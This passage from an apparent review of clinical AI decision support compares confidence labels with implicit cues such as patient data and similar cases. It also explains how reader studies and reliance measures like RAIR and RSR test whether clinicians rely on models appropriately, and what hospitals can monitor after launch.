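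A better-calibrated probability would not stop a radiologist from counting the same shadow twice, once in her own reading and once in the AI's. To avoid that, she has to know that the AI relied on the shadow, which a mark on the image could show. This is an argument for combining a mark with a probability, but the experiment varied only the AI's probability and the patient's history, so it didn't test that combination.

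### Raw data alone or a label alone

None of these three experiments compared raw patient data alone with a confidence label alone. Xu and colleagues showed everyone the photograph, so the raw data never varied. The SepsisVision experiment compared two kinds of explanation, using displays that differed in several ways at once. In the radiology experiment, the AI's probability was both its output and the only sign of its certainty. Radiologists who saw the patient's history without the AI had no output to accept or reject.

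The heartbeat study came closer to comparing the two directly. Physicians agreed with fewer wrong predictions when they saw similar beats than when they saw a probability with highlights. But the highlights also differed between the two displays, so they may also have affected the result. In the melanoma study, clinicians saw the AI's certainty and its explanations together.

A clean comparison would give clinicians the same outputs, some of them wrong, for the same patients. One group would see the patient's data without a confidence label, and another would see the label without the data. No ward would hide a patient's chart, but doing so in a trial would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the label. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, calls for trials of a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation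 and its uncertainty. Such a trial would also need a group that sees the prediction and its uncertainty without the explanation, to show how well the label works by itself.

Other reviews show that evidence on safety is thin. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions, of which 23 reported a benefit. Only six measured safety, and of those, two found an improvement and two found harm. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in the clinic. In one, health workers saw boxes with confidence scores, which combine an implicit cue with a label. None of the 20 tested whether explanations changed decisions.

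### Explanations and probabilities on puzzles

Experiments outside medicine have compared explanations with probabilities more directly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 100 people look for the missing panel in a pattern of shapes and 80 people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on about six of every ten problems. In the table, "errors corrected" is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

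| What people saw | Visual: accuracy | Visual: errors corrected | Verbal: accuracy | Verbal: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer with a probability for each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| AI answer with a language-model explanation | No significant difference | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |

On the verbal problems, the explanation was clearly better, and only people who saw it beat the AI's 60%. On the visual puzzles, probabilities led to the most corrections, but the differences between displays were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities for those puzzles also came from different AI models, whose errors may have differed in how easy they were to spot.

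The contrast probably arises partly because readers can check a verbal argument line by line, whereas a claim about a pattern of shapes is harder to check, as is one about an "irregular border" for someone who has never studied moles. This would also explain why fluent explanations misled lay people in the skin experiment. Cohen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the best display depends on the task.

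In a separate test, 27 people saw the AI's answer to a visual puzzle first and an explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation did not improve accuracy further, but it made them more confident.

### A decision table

A designer who has to choose now can ask five questions about the setting. In the table, "weak" evidence is indirect or comes from very few clinicians, and "moderate" evidence comes from several experiments that agree, though most tested lay people.

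| Question | When to favour implicit cues | When to favour a confidence label | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the clinician check the output from visible data? | Yes, as with a detached sensor | No, as with a one-year risk of death | Weak: one small heartbeat study and the puzzle experiments |
| How expert is the clinician in this task? | Experienced enough to interpret the data | Less experienced, with a short and fixed display | Weak: 17 clinicians in the sepsis study, with no label tested |
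| How much time is there? | Minutes | Seconds | Weak: researchers timed clinicians but did not put them under pressure |
| Has the site checked the label's calibration? | No, or the check went badly | Yes, including for important groups of patients | Moderate: online experiments with lay people |
| How costly is a missed case? | Costly, to help clinicians check reassuring results | Costly, if the label gives the risk of the dangerous condition | Weak for the displays, though the arithmetic is sound |

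The calibration question comes first because a "no" rules out the label regardless of the other answers. A hospital that hasn't checked its labels can't know whether they would do harm, as the worst model's labels did in the online experiment with distorted photographs.

A clinician's expertise and available time often favour different designs. A junior doctor on a night shift has little time, which favours a label, but is also among the least able to notice when the label is wrong. The label makes the display quicker to read but doesn't help the doctor catch such errors, so the hospital still needs a senior colleague for the doctor to call.

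The cost of a missed case favours both kinds of cue for different reasons. A calibrated risk lets a clinician compare the chance of disease with the point at which it is worth acting:

threshold = cost of unnecessary action / (cost of unnecessary action + cost of a missed case)

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as acting unnecessarily, clinicians should act when the risk of disease is above 1/20, or 5%. A result of "no disease, 90% confident" means a 10% risk, which is twice that threshold. Heat maps and lists of similar cases can't provide this probability. But many clinicians will read "90% confident" as a reason to stop looking, so the label should show the risk of disease instead.

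Implicit cues are useful because clinicians tend to accept reassuring results. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists who used software to detect blood clots in the lungs during routine work accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Follow-up scans were more likely to support them when they diagnosed a clot despite a negative result than when they rejected a positive one. This pattern suggests that designers, who usually focus on explaining alerts, should give clinicians at least as much help with negative results.

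### A sepsis score at the bedside

The answers for a bedside sepsis score are mixed. Clinicians can check the blood pressure and see that the lactate is missing, but they can't confirm from the screen what will happen in the next four hours. The users range from new nurses to senior intensive care doctors. A missed case can be fatal, but the immediate response to an alert is to examine the patient, which takes little effort.

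Clinicians' time is usually the tightest limit. Clinicians told Zhang and colleagues that their hospital's existing score produced too many false alerts, and they had to write a note explaining why they had taken no action each time they dismissed one. If a doctor gets 20 alerts in a shift, reading the display takes five minutes in total at 15 seconds per alert, but an hour at three minutes per alert.

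This favours a short, fixed display built around the patient's data. For the patient with a 50% risk, it could show the score and blood pressure on one time axis, the white cell count, and the words "lactate not measured". The intensive care clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study found such charts highly usable, particularly compared with their existing records.

Displays should drop the label "82% confident", because it doesn't tell the doctor what is uncertain. If the hospital has counted past outcomes, it can show the score's local accuracy beside the missing data that explains it, for example "Lactate not measured: score correct for 70% of such patients". The doctor can then order a lactate test.

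The display also has to work for patients who never trigger an alert. A risk of 8% is reassuring if the measurements are recent, but not if the last blood pressure is six hours old. Greying out a score based on old data would warn a nurse glancing through a list of patients, even when nobody has time to open the chart.

### A skin-lesion tool in primary care

A skin-lesion tool needs a different balance, because a family doctor can see the lesion but may not be able to check the diagnosis. Without help, the physicians in the skin experiment gave the right condition as their first diagnosis for about one photograph in nine. They had no medical history and could not examine the patient, so they would probably do better in a clinic, but few could have relied on what they saw to overrule the model.

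Doctors in this position need a well-calibrated label more than intensive care doctors do. Their decision is also simpler, since for a suspicious mole they mostly need to decide whether to refer the patient. The most useful label is therefore the risk of skin cancer, shown beside the practice's referral threshold. A doctor who sees "Melanoma risk 6%, refer above 3%" would refer the patient, but might send the same patient home after seeing "benign, 94% confident".

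Calibration is difficult, however, because melanoma is much rarer in primary care than in most collections of images. Xu and colleagues' training images included about one melanoma for every three ordinary moles. Suppose a model learned from that mix, and that only 2% of the moles in a practice are melanomas. An output of 50% means that the image has multiplied the odds of melanoma by about 2.8. Applied to the practice's patients, the same evidence gives:

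2/98 × 2.8 = 0.057, which is a risk of about 5%

A practice that showed the original 50% would alarm patients and flood the local dermatology clinic.

The developer should also check calibration separately for lighter and darker skin. The model that physicians used in the experiment scored 0.78 at ranking cases on light skin but 0.69 on dark skin, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had trained it to reduce the gap. They cite an earlier experiment in which a tool with 47% accuracy widened the difference in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin.

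Similar images can support the confidence label if they show competing diagnoses. For example, a tool could show the closest confirmed melanoma beside the closest confirmed mole. The images in Xu and colleagues' experiment did not show competing diagnoses.

A written explanation from a language model should not appear by default. GPT-4V had to justify the diagnosis it was given, so it produced reasons for wrong diagnoses as readily as for right ones. Such an explanation is no evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with these explanations than without AI, but their diagnoses improved least with them.

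### Displays that combine both

Most displays will contain both implicit cues and confidence labels, and the two together can help clinicians more than either alone. Of the 200 sepsis alerts in the earlier example, 140 were right and 44 conflicted visibly with the patient's data. Suppose the model labels half of the alerts "80%" and half "60%", and both labels are calibrated. The table shows one way the alerts could divide.

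| | Data fit the alert | Data conflict with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Label of 80% | 75 of 85 right (88%) | 5 of 15 right (33%) |
| Label of 60% | 51 of 71 right (72%) | 9 of 29 right (31%) |

A doctor who used only the label could sort the alerts into two groups, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Sorting by the data alone would give groups that are right 81% and 32% of the time. With both, the doctor can pick out 85 alerts that are right 88% of the time. When the data conflict with the alert, though, the label makes almost no difference, and the doctor should look for the cause of the conflict whatever the label is. Real alerts might divide quite differently, so a hospital would have to count its own.

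The benefit depends on the two cues carrying different information. A high confidence score, a bright heat map and a fluent explanation can all come from the same output, so they are not necessarily three separate reasons to believe a diagnosis. A clinician who treats them as independent makes the same mistake about overlap as the radiologists. Measuring blood pressure again by hand is more useful than another picture of the model's reasoning because it adds independent information.

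More cues also give clinicians more to read. The clinicians who tried SepsisVision independently proposed a hybrid of its two displays. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple, structured default with interactive features available on request, but they didn't test the hybrid. With it, less experienced clinicians would probably avoid the display on which they did worst, but only if they left the extra features closed.

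Xu and colleagues suggest basing the display on the clinician's own first diagnosis. The screen shows a brief reason if that diagnosis matches the AI's, and adds similar cases or conflicting features if it doesn't. This concentrates effort on disagreements, but it wouldn't help when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. A designer could address some of those cases by also showing the extra evidence when the confidence label is low or the input is unfamiliar.

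In the skin experiment, lay people who saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own deferred to it 8.4 percentage points more often on average, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with the language-model explanation. Final accuracy was similar whichever diagnosis came first. Asking users for their own diagnosis first is therefore a reasonable precaution for a skin tool, where it takes a few seconds, but it is much harder to justify for a sepsis alert that interrupts a nurse at another patient's bedside.

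## Testing whether a display leads clinicians to rely on the model correctly

A display that looks sensible can still lead clinicians to follow wrong outputs, so a hospital should test it before using it with patients. The usual test is a reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases under different display conditions. The researchers know the right answer to each case, so they can tell whether a clinician should have followed the model.

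### Setting up a reader study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its sepsis screen would work better with the line "Lactate not measured: score correct for 70% of such patients". It could run the study like this:

1. Recruit the nurses and doctors who will use the screen, in roughly the mix that works on the ward.
2. Choose past patients with known outcomes, including many for whom the model was wrong.
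3. Include right and wrong outputs at both high and low stated confidence.
4. Make two versions of the screen that differ only in the new line.
5. Show each clinician half of the patients in each version, and assign the versions at random so that every patient appears in both.
6. Record the clinician's decision before the output appears, and again afterwards.
7. Time each case, and set a limit that resembles a real shift.
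8. Don't tell clinicians which answers were right until the end.

Behzad and colleagues followed the third step in their income experiment, where the model had low confidence in half of its errors and high confidence in the other half. The step matters because an ordinary sample contains few confident errors. The table uses invented figures for one display.

| Model's output | Cases in the test | Outputs per 1,000 in practice | Final decisions correct |
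|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 12 | 760 | 95% |
| Right, low confidence | 12 | 140 | 85% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 8 | 40 | 40% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 8 | 60 | 65% |

A random sample of 40 patients would contain only one or two confident errors, too few to show that clinicians get most of them wrong. But the extra errors in the test also make it harder than work on the ward. Clinicians are right in 75% of the test cases, and would be right about 90% of the time in practice if they behaved the same way. The hospital should therefore report each row separately and use the real frequencies to estimate overall accuracy. The extra errors are also the reason for the eighth step, because feedback during the test would teach clinicians to distrust a label that is accurate on the ward.

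Recording a first decision could make the test exaggerate underreliance, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. A second group that sees the output immediately would show whether this happens.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Clinicians can agree with a model without relying on it, so in 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that compare a person's first answer with their final one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applies them only to cases where the person and the system initially disagreed.

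Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the model was right:

RAIR = cases where the clinician switched to the model's answer / all such cases

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the clinician was first right and the model was wrong:

RSR = cases where the clinician kept the first answer / all such cases

A perfect clinician would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. A clinician who always copied the model would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who ignored it would score the reverse.

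The 2025 dermatology paper *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* shows how to calculate them. In its experiment, run between June and September 2023, 223 dermatologists each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw a simulated AI rating on the same scale and could change their answer. The AI's rating was wrong for five of the 24 images.

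| First answer | AI | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

The first two rows give the two measures:

RAIR = 139 / (139 + 1,245) = 139 / 1,384 = 10.04%

RSR = 487 / (487 + 82) = 487 / 569 = 85.6%

The dermatologists kept nine in ten of their wrong answers when the AI could have corrected them. They missed 1,245 corrections, while the AI misled them only 82 times, so underreliance was a much bigger problem than overreliance.

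Overall accuracy would not have revealed this. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right 79% of the time, but the dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, which could suggest that the AI's advice was of little use. A group with the opposite fault could also have reached 65%, by accepting 554 corrections (a RAIR of 40%) and being misled by the AI 497 times (an RSR of 13%).

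The high RSR does not mean that the dermatologists were good at spotting the AI's errors. When they disagreed with the AI, they gave up a right answer more often (14.4% of cases) than a wrong one (10.0%). The researchers report that participants relied slightly more on correct advice, but they measured reliance by how far people moved along the scale, regardless of their final answer. The scoring may explain some of this conflict, because ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so a small loss of certainty could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Either way, the dermatologists mostly ignored the AI, so they rarely adopted its errors or benefited from its corrections.

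The display gave dermatologists little help in telling when the AI was wrong. The researchers set the AI's ratings at random between 15 and 25 points from the ends of the scale, so a wrong rating looked as confident as a right one. The five images that the AI got wrong were also harder. Before seeing the AI's ratings, dermatologists judged these images correctly 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the rest.

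This experiment also shows how many wrong outputs a test needs. Each dermatologist saw five, but on average fewer than three counted toward the RSR, because it excludes cases the dermatologist initially got wrong. With 20 dermatologists instead of 223, about 51 cases would have counted, and the 95% interval around an RSR of 86% would have run from roughly 74% to 93%. With an interval that wide, the test could detect only a large difference between two displays.

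Later work suggests that other clinicians respond much as dermatologists do. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) reports simulations in six diagnostic settings with over 300 medical professionals, who also answered before seeing the AI's output. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and underreliance was more common than overreliance.

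These papers use different terms for reliance, so comparing them requires checking what each term means. The dermatologist study, for example, calls its 139 successful corrections "beneficial overreliance". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) has a table showing how the terms correspond.

RAIR and RSR also don't show how a clinician reached the final answer. A doctor who rejects every alert gets the same credit for rejecting a wrong one as a doctor who checked the chart first. Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026), in *From Confidence to Checking*, propose an experiment on what clinicians do when they disagree with an AI system. It would test whether explanations, and prompts that force clinicians to stop and think, affect how they monitor their own judgment and what they do next. The paper has no results, but a reader study could already record simple checks,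 such as whether a doctor opened the laboratory results before dismissing an alert.

### Measuring reliance on a numerical estimate

RAIR and RSR only work when answers are either right or wrong. An estimate of fetal age can be off by three days or by 30, so Nicolson and colleagues devised another measure for their ultrasound study of ten clinicians. It is based on whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and whether the clinician then revised their estimate towards the model's.

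Suppose a fetus is 210 days old and a sonographer first estimates 196 days, an error of 14.

| Model's estimate | Sonographer moves towards it | Sonographer does not |
|---|---|---|
| 203 days (7 days out) | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| 231 days (21 days out) | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The measure avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate, but a change that makes an estimate more accurate can still count as overreliance. This happens if the true value is 210 days, the model estimates 231, and the sonographer moves from 196 to 208, even though her error falls from 14 days to two. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they wanted to judge whether relying on the model was justified, not whether it happened to help.

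The participants estimated the age of the same 65 fetuses in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first, saw the model's estimates in the second, and also saw its explanations in the third.

| | Alone | With estimates | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

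The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done even better by copying it. In the third stage, underreliance was more than twice as common as overreliance. Neither the fall in error nor the rise in appropriate reliance between the last two stages was statistically significant. The published test for the error treats the two stages as if they involved different people. Comparing each participant's errors in the two stages, using the published individual results, gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 4.5 days to a rise of 1.7 days, so the effect of the explanations remains uncertain.

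Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The table lists, for five of the ten participants, how often their estimates fell within the model's suggested range and how their average error changed when the explanations appeared.

| Participant | Agreement with estimates only | Agreement with explanations too | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
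| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including participants' age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but they gave that opinion only after the third stage. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that explanations will help its junior or senior staff. A report on a reader study should include each clinician's results as well as the average.

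### Why a second reading needs a control

The sonographers always saw the explanations last, on their third look at the same images, so the effect of the explanations is hard to separate from the effect of repeated viewing. A mammogram study has a similar problem. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania read mammograms of 223 breasts. They gave each breast a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they read the images again with AI markings and a suspicion level, and could also see their own first answers.

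Confidence changed in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings and the category in 9.7%. Cîrlig and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of AI on these changes from that of repeat reading. Nobody read the images a second time without AI, and a resident who sees a mammogram again after another month of training may feel surer of it anyway.

A control group would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of rereading the images. If other residents reread the images without AI and changed their confidence in 12% of readings, the AI would account for only about seven of the 19 percentage points. Researchers could also use the same residents and randomly select half of the images to come with AI in the second session.

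The direction of the changes is better evidence that the AI had some influence. When the AI rated a breast highly suspicious, residents raised their category 63 times and lowered it 3 times. When it found nothing, they raised their category 12 times and lowered it 67 times. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a careful second look at a suspicious breast would also tend to raise the category.

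In 325 readings, only the residents' confidence changed. They attributed 83% of these changes to trusting the AI over their first judgment, and 5.5% to a finding the AI had flagged. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents mostly became more confident, with little sign that their answers had improved.

### How tests mislead

Developers often collect satisfaction ratings because doing so is easy. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, 29 physicians and medical students in Portugal used an AI assistant for five working days and rated its support for their decisions 4.16 out of 5. Only 16 completed the final evaluation, and there was no comparison group. The ratings also don't show whether anyone rejected a wrong answer. Satisfaction can fall while performance improves. The sonographers made fewer errors with the model's help, but their comfort with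 using such a model in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 by the end. The dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, meaning they switched to its answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Many studies can't measure overreliance. According to the review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, 33 of the studies it covers (73%) measured clinicians' performance, but only two measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice. If most of a model's outputs are right, overall accuracy can be high even when clinicians accept nearly every error. Fredriksdotter and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians were weak at resisting errors only because they had put a wrong prediction in every set of three.

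The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These radiologists overrelied on the AI, whereas the dermatologists underrelied on theirs. The procedure may explain part of this difference, because the dermatologists had committed to an answer first and the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

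A study can also measure the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of risk, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. A test that recorded only the category would have counted these cases as successes.

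Lay participants are cheaper to recruit than clinicians but may behave differently. The dermatologists had a higher RSR and a lower RAIR than members of the public who had matched paintings to art periods in an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Still, a display tuned to correct the public's overreliance could make the dermatologists' underreliance worse. Even the clinicians a model is meant for may behave differently at a desk than with a patient. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

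Finally, a session of an hour or two can't show what clinicians do after months of use. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that they learn where a tool tends to go wrong and recheck those findings. But this is self-reported, and physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues mostly failed to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI.

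Frequent false alarms can also tire clinicians. Suppose a detector for bleeding in the brain catches 90% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal scans. In a reader study where half of the scans show a bleed, 90% of its alerts are right. In a service where 5% of scans show a bleed, 1,000 scans produce 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only 32% of alerts are right. Many radiologists surveyed for *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* saw false positives as a major practical barrier.

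### How clinicians respond to displays in use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest field study covered here. It followed 119 radiologists and more than 460,000 women screened for breast cancer in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged unsuspicious examinations as "normal" in the work list. If a radiologist read an examination as unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software then showed an alert and marked the area. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it.

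Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the software's 2,233 alerts (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because each alert followed an unaided reading, the data are almost enough to calculate RAIR, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts marked a real cancer. RAIR would be 91% (204 of 224) if 20 did, and 50% (204 of 404) if 200 did. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

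Researchers should study the "normal" tag as closely as the alert. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on those that set off the alert. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists with AI support found 1.3 cancers per 10,000, and those without it found 2.3. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, the women were not randomly assigned, and radiologists with AI support recalled a slightly larger share of the women rated normal.

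Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI software at first lacked a synchronised zoom, and its annotations did not display well in colleagues' programs. An alert in the AI software cannot help a radiologist who has opened the images in another program. A reader study with one fixed screen would not have revealed this problem.

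Clinicians ignored good advice in a second field study. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that checks records at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each step of a visit green (no concerns), yellow (moderate concerns, which the clinician can open) or red (a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge). A red rating reflects both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so the clinician can't tell from it how sure the model is.

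From January to April 2025, the clinics gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of their clinicians. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the ratings without showing them. Penda could then compare how often visits in each group ended with a red rating still in place. In the first month, this happened only slightly less often among clinicians who saw the alerts, although Penda's reviewers judged the alerts generally sound. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. After that, the share of visits ending with a red rating fell substantially among clinicians who saw the alerts.

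Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said that it had improved their care. Penda could not have learned from this that they had at first left most red alerts unresolved. The "left in red" rate is more useful, but it measures only compliance. Obeying a wrong alert improves a clinician's rate, so ranking clinicians by it gives them a reason to obey alerts even when they are wrong. Penda could reduce this risk by regularly reviewing a sample of the alerts that clinicians obeyed as well as those they ignored.

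### What to monitor after launch

A hospital can collect most of what it needs from the software's own records.

| What to record | What would be a warning |
|---|---|
| How often clinicians follow outputs that prove right and outputs that prove wrong | Both rates rise together |
| Time spent on each output, by label | Clinicians barely look at "high confidence" cases |
| Outcomes of overridden outputs | Many overridden outputs were right |
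| Accuracy at each confidence level | The label no longer matches the results |
| How often clinicians open the tool or see its alerts | They avoid it for certain patients |
| Performance on occasional cases without the model | Clinicians' own accuracy falls |

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that Penda's clinicians used its tool in 47% of visits eight months after its introduction, and that some bypassed it because they felt sure of themselves. The last row of the table concerns deskilling, the loss of ability through long reliance on automation. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists deskilling among the risks of AI in diagnosis.

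The hospital should also repeat its calibration check after every software update. During the German study, the manufacturer updated the AI models three times.

To follow changes in reliance, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on a computer, models each reader's agreement with the AI over successive sessions:

log-odds of agreement = starting level + (change per session × session number) + reader's own tendency

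If a reader initially agrees with the model 80% of the time and the log-odds of agreement rise by 0.05 per session, agreement reaches 92% after 20 sessions. The reader may have learned that the model is good or may have stopped checking it. Only the measure in the first row of the table can distinguish these explanations, because a reader who has learned when to trust the model will follow more of its correct outputs without following more of its incorrect ones.

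After launch, it becomes harder to tell which of a sepsis score's outputs were right. If an alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record, even if the treatment prevented it. Better responses to alerts will therefore make the model appear less accurate. Running the model in shadow mode before launch, with its outputs hidden from clinicians, lets the hospital measure its accuracy before alerts can affect the results and see how clinicians decide without them.
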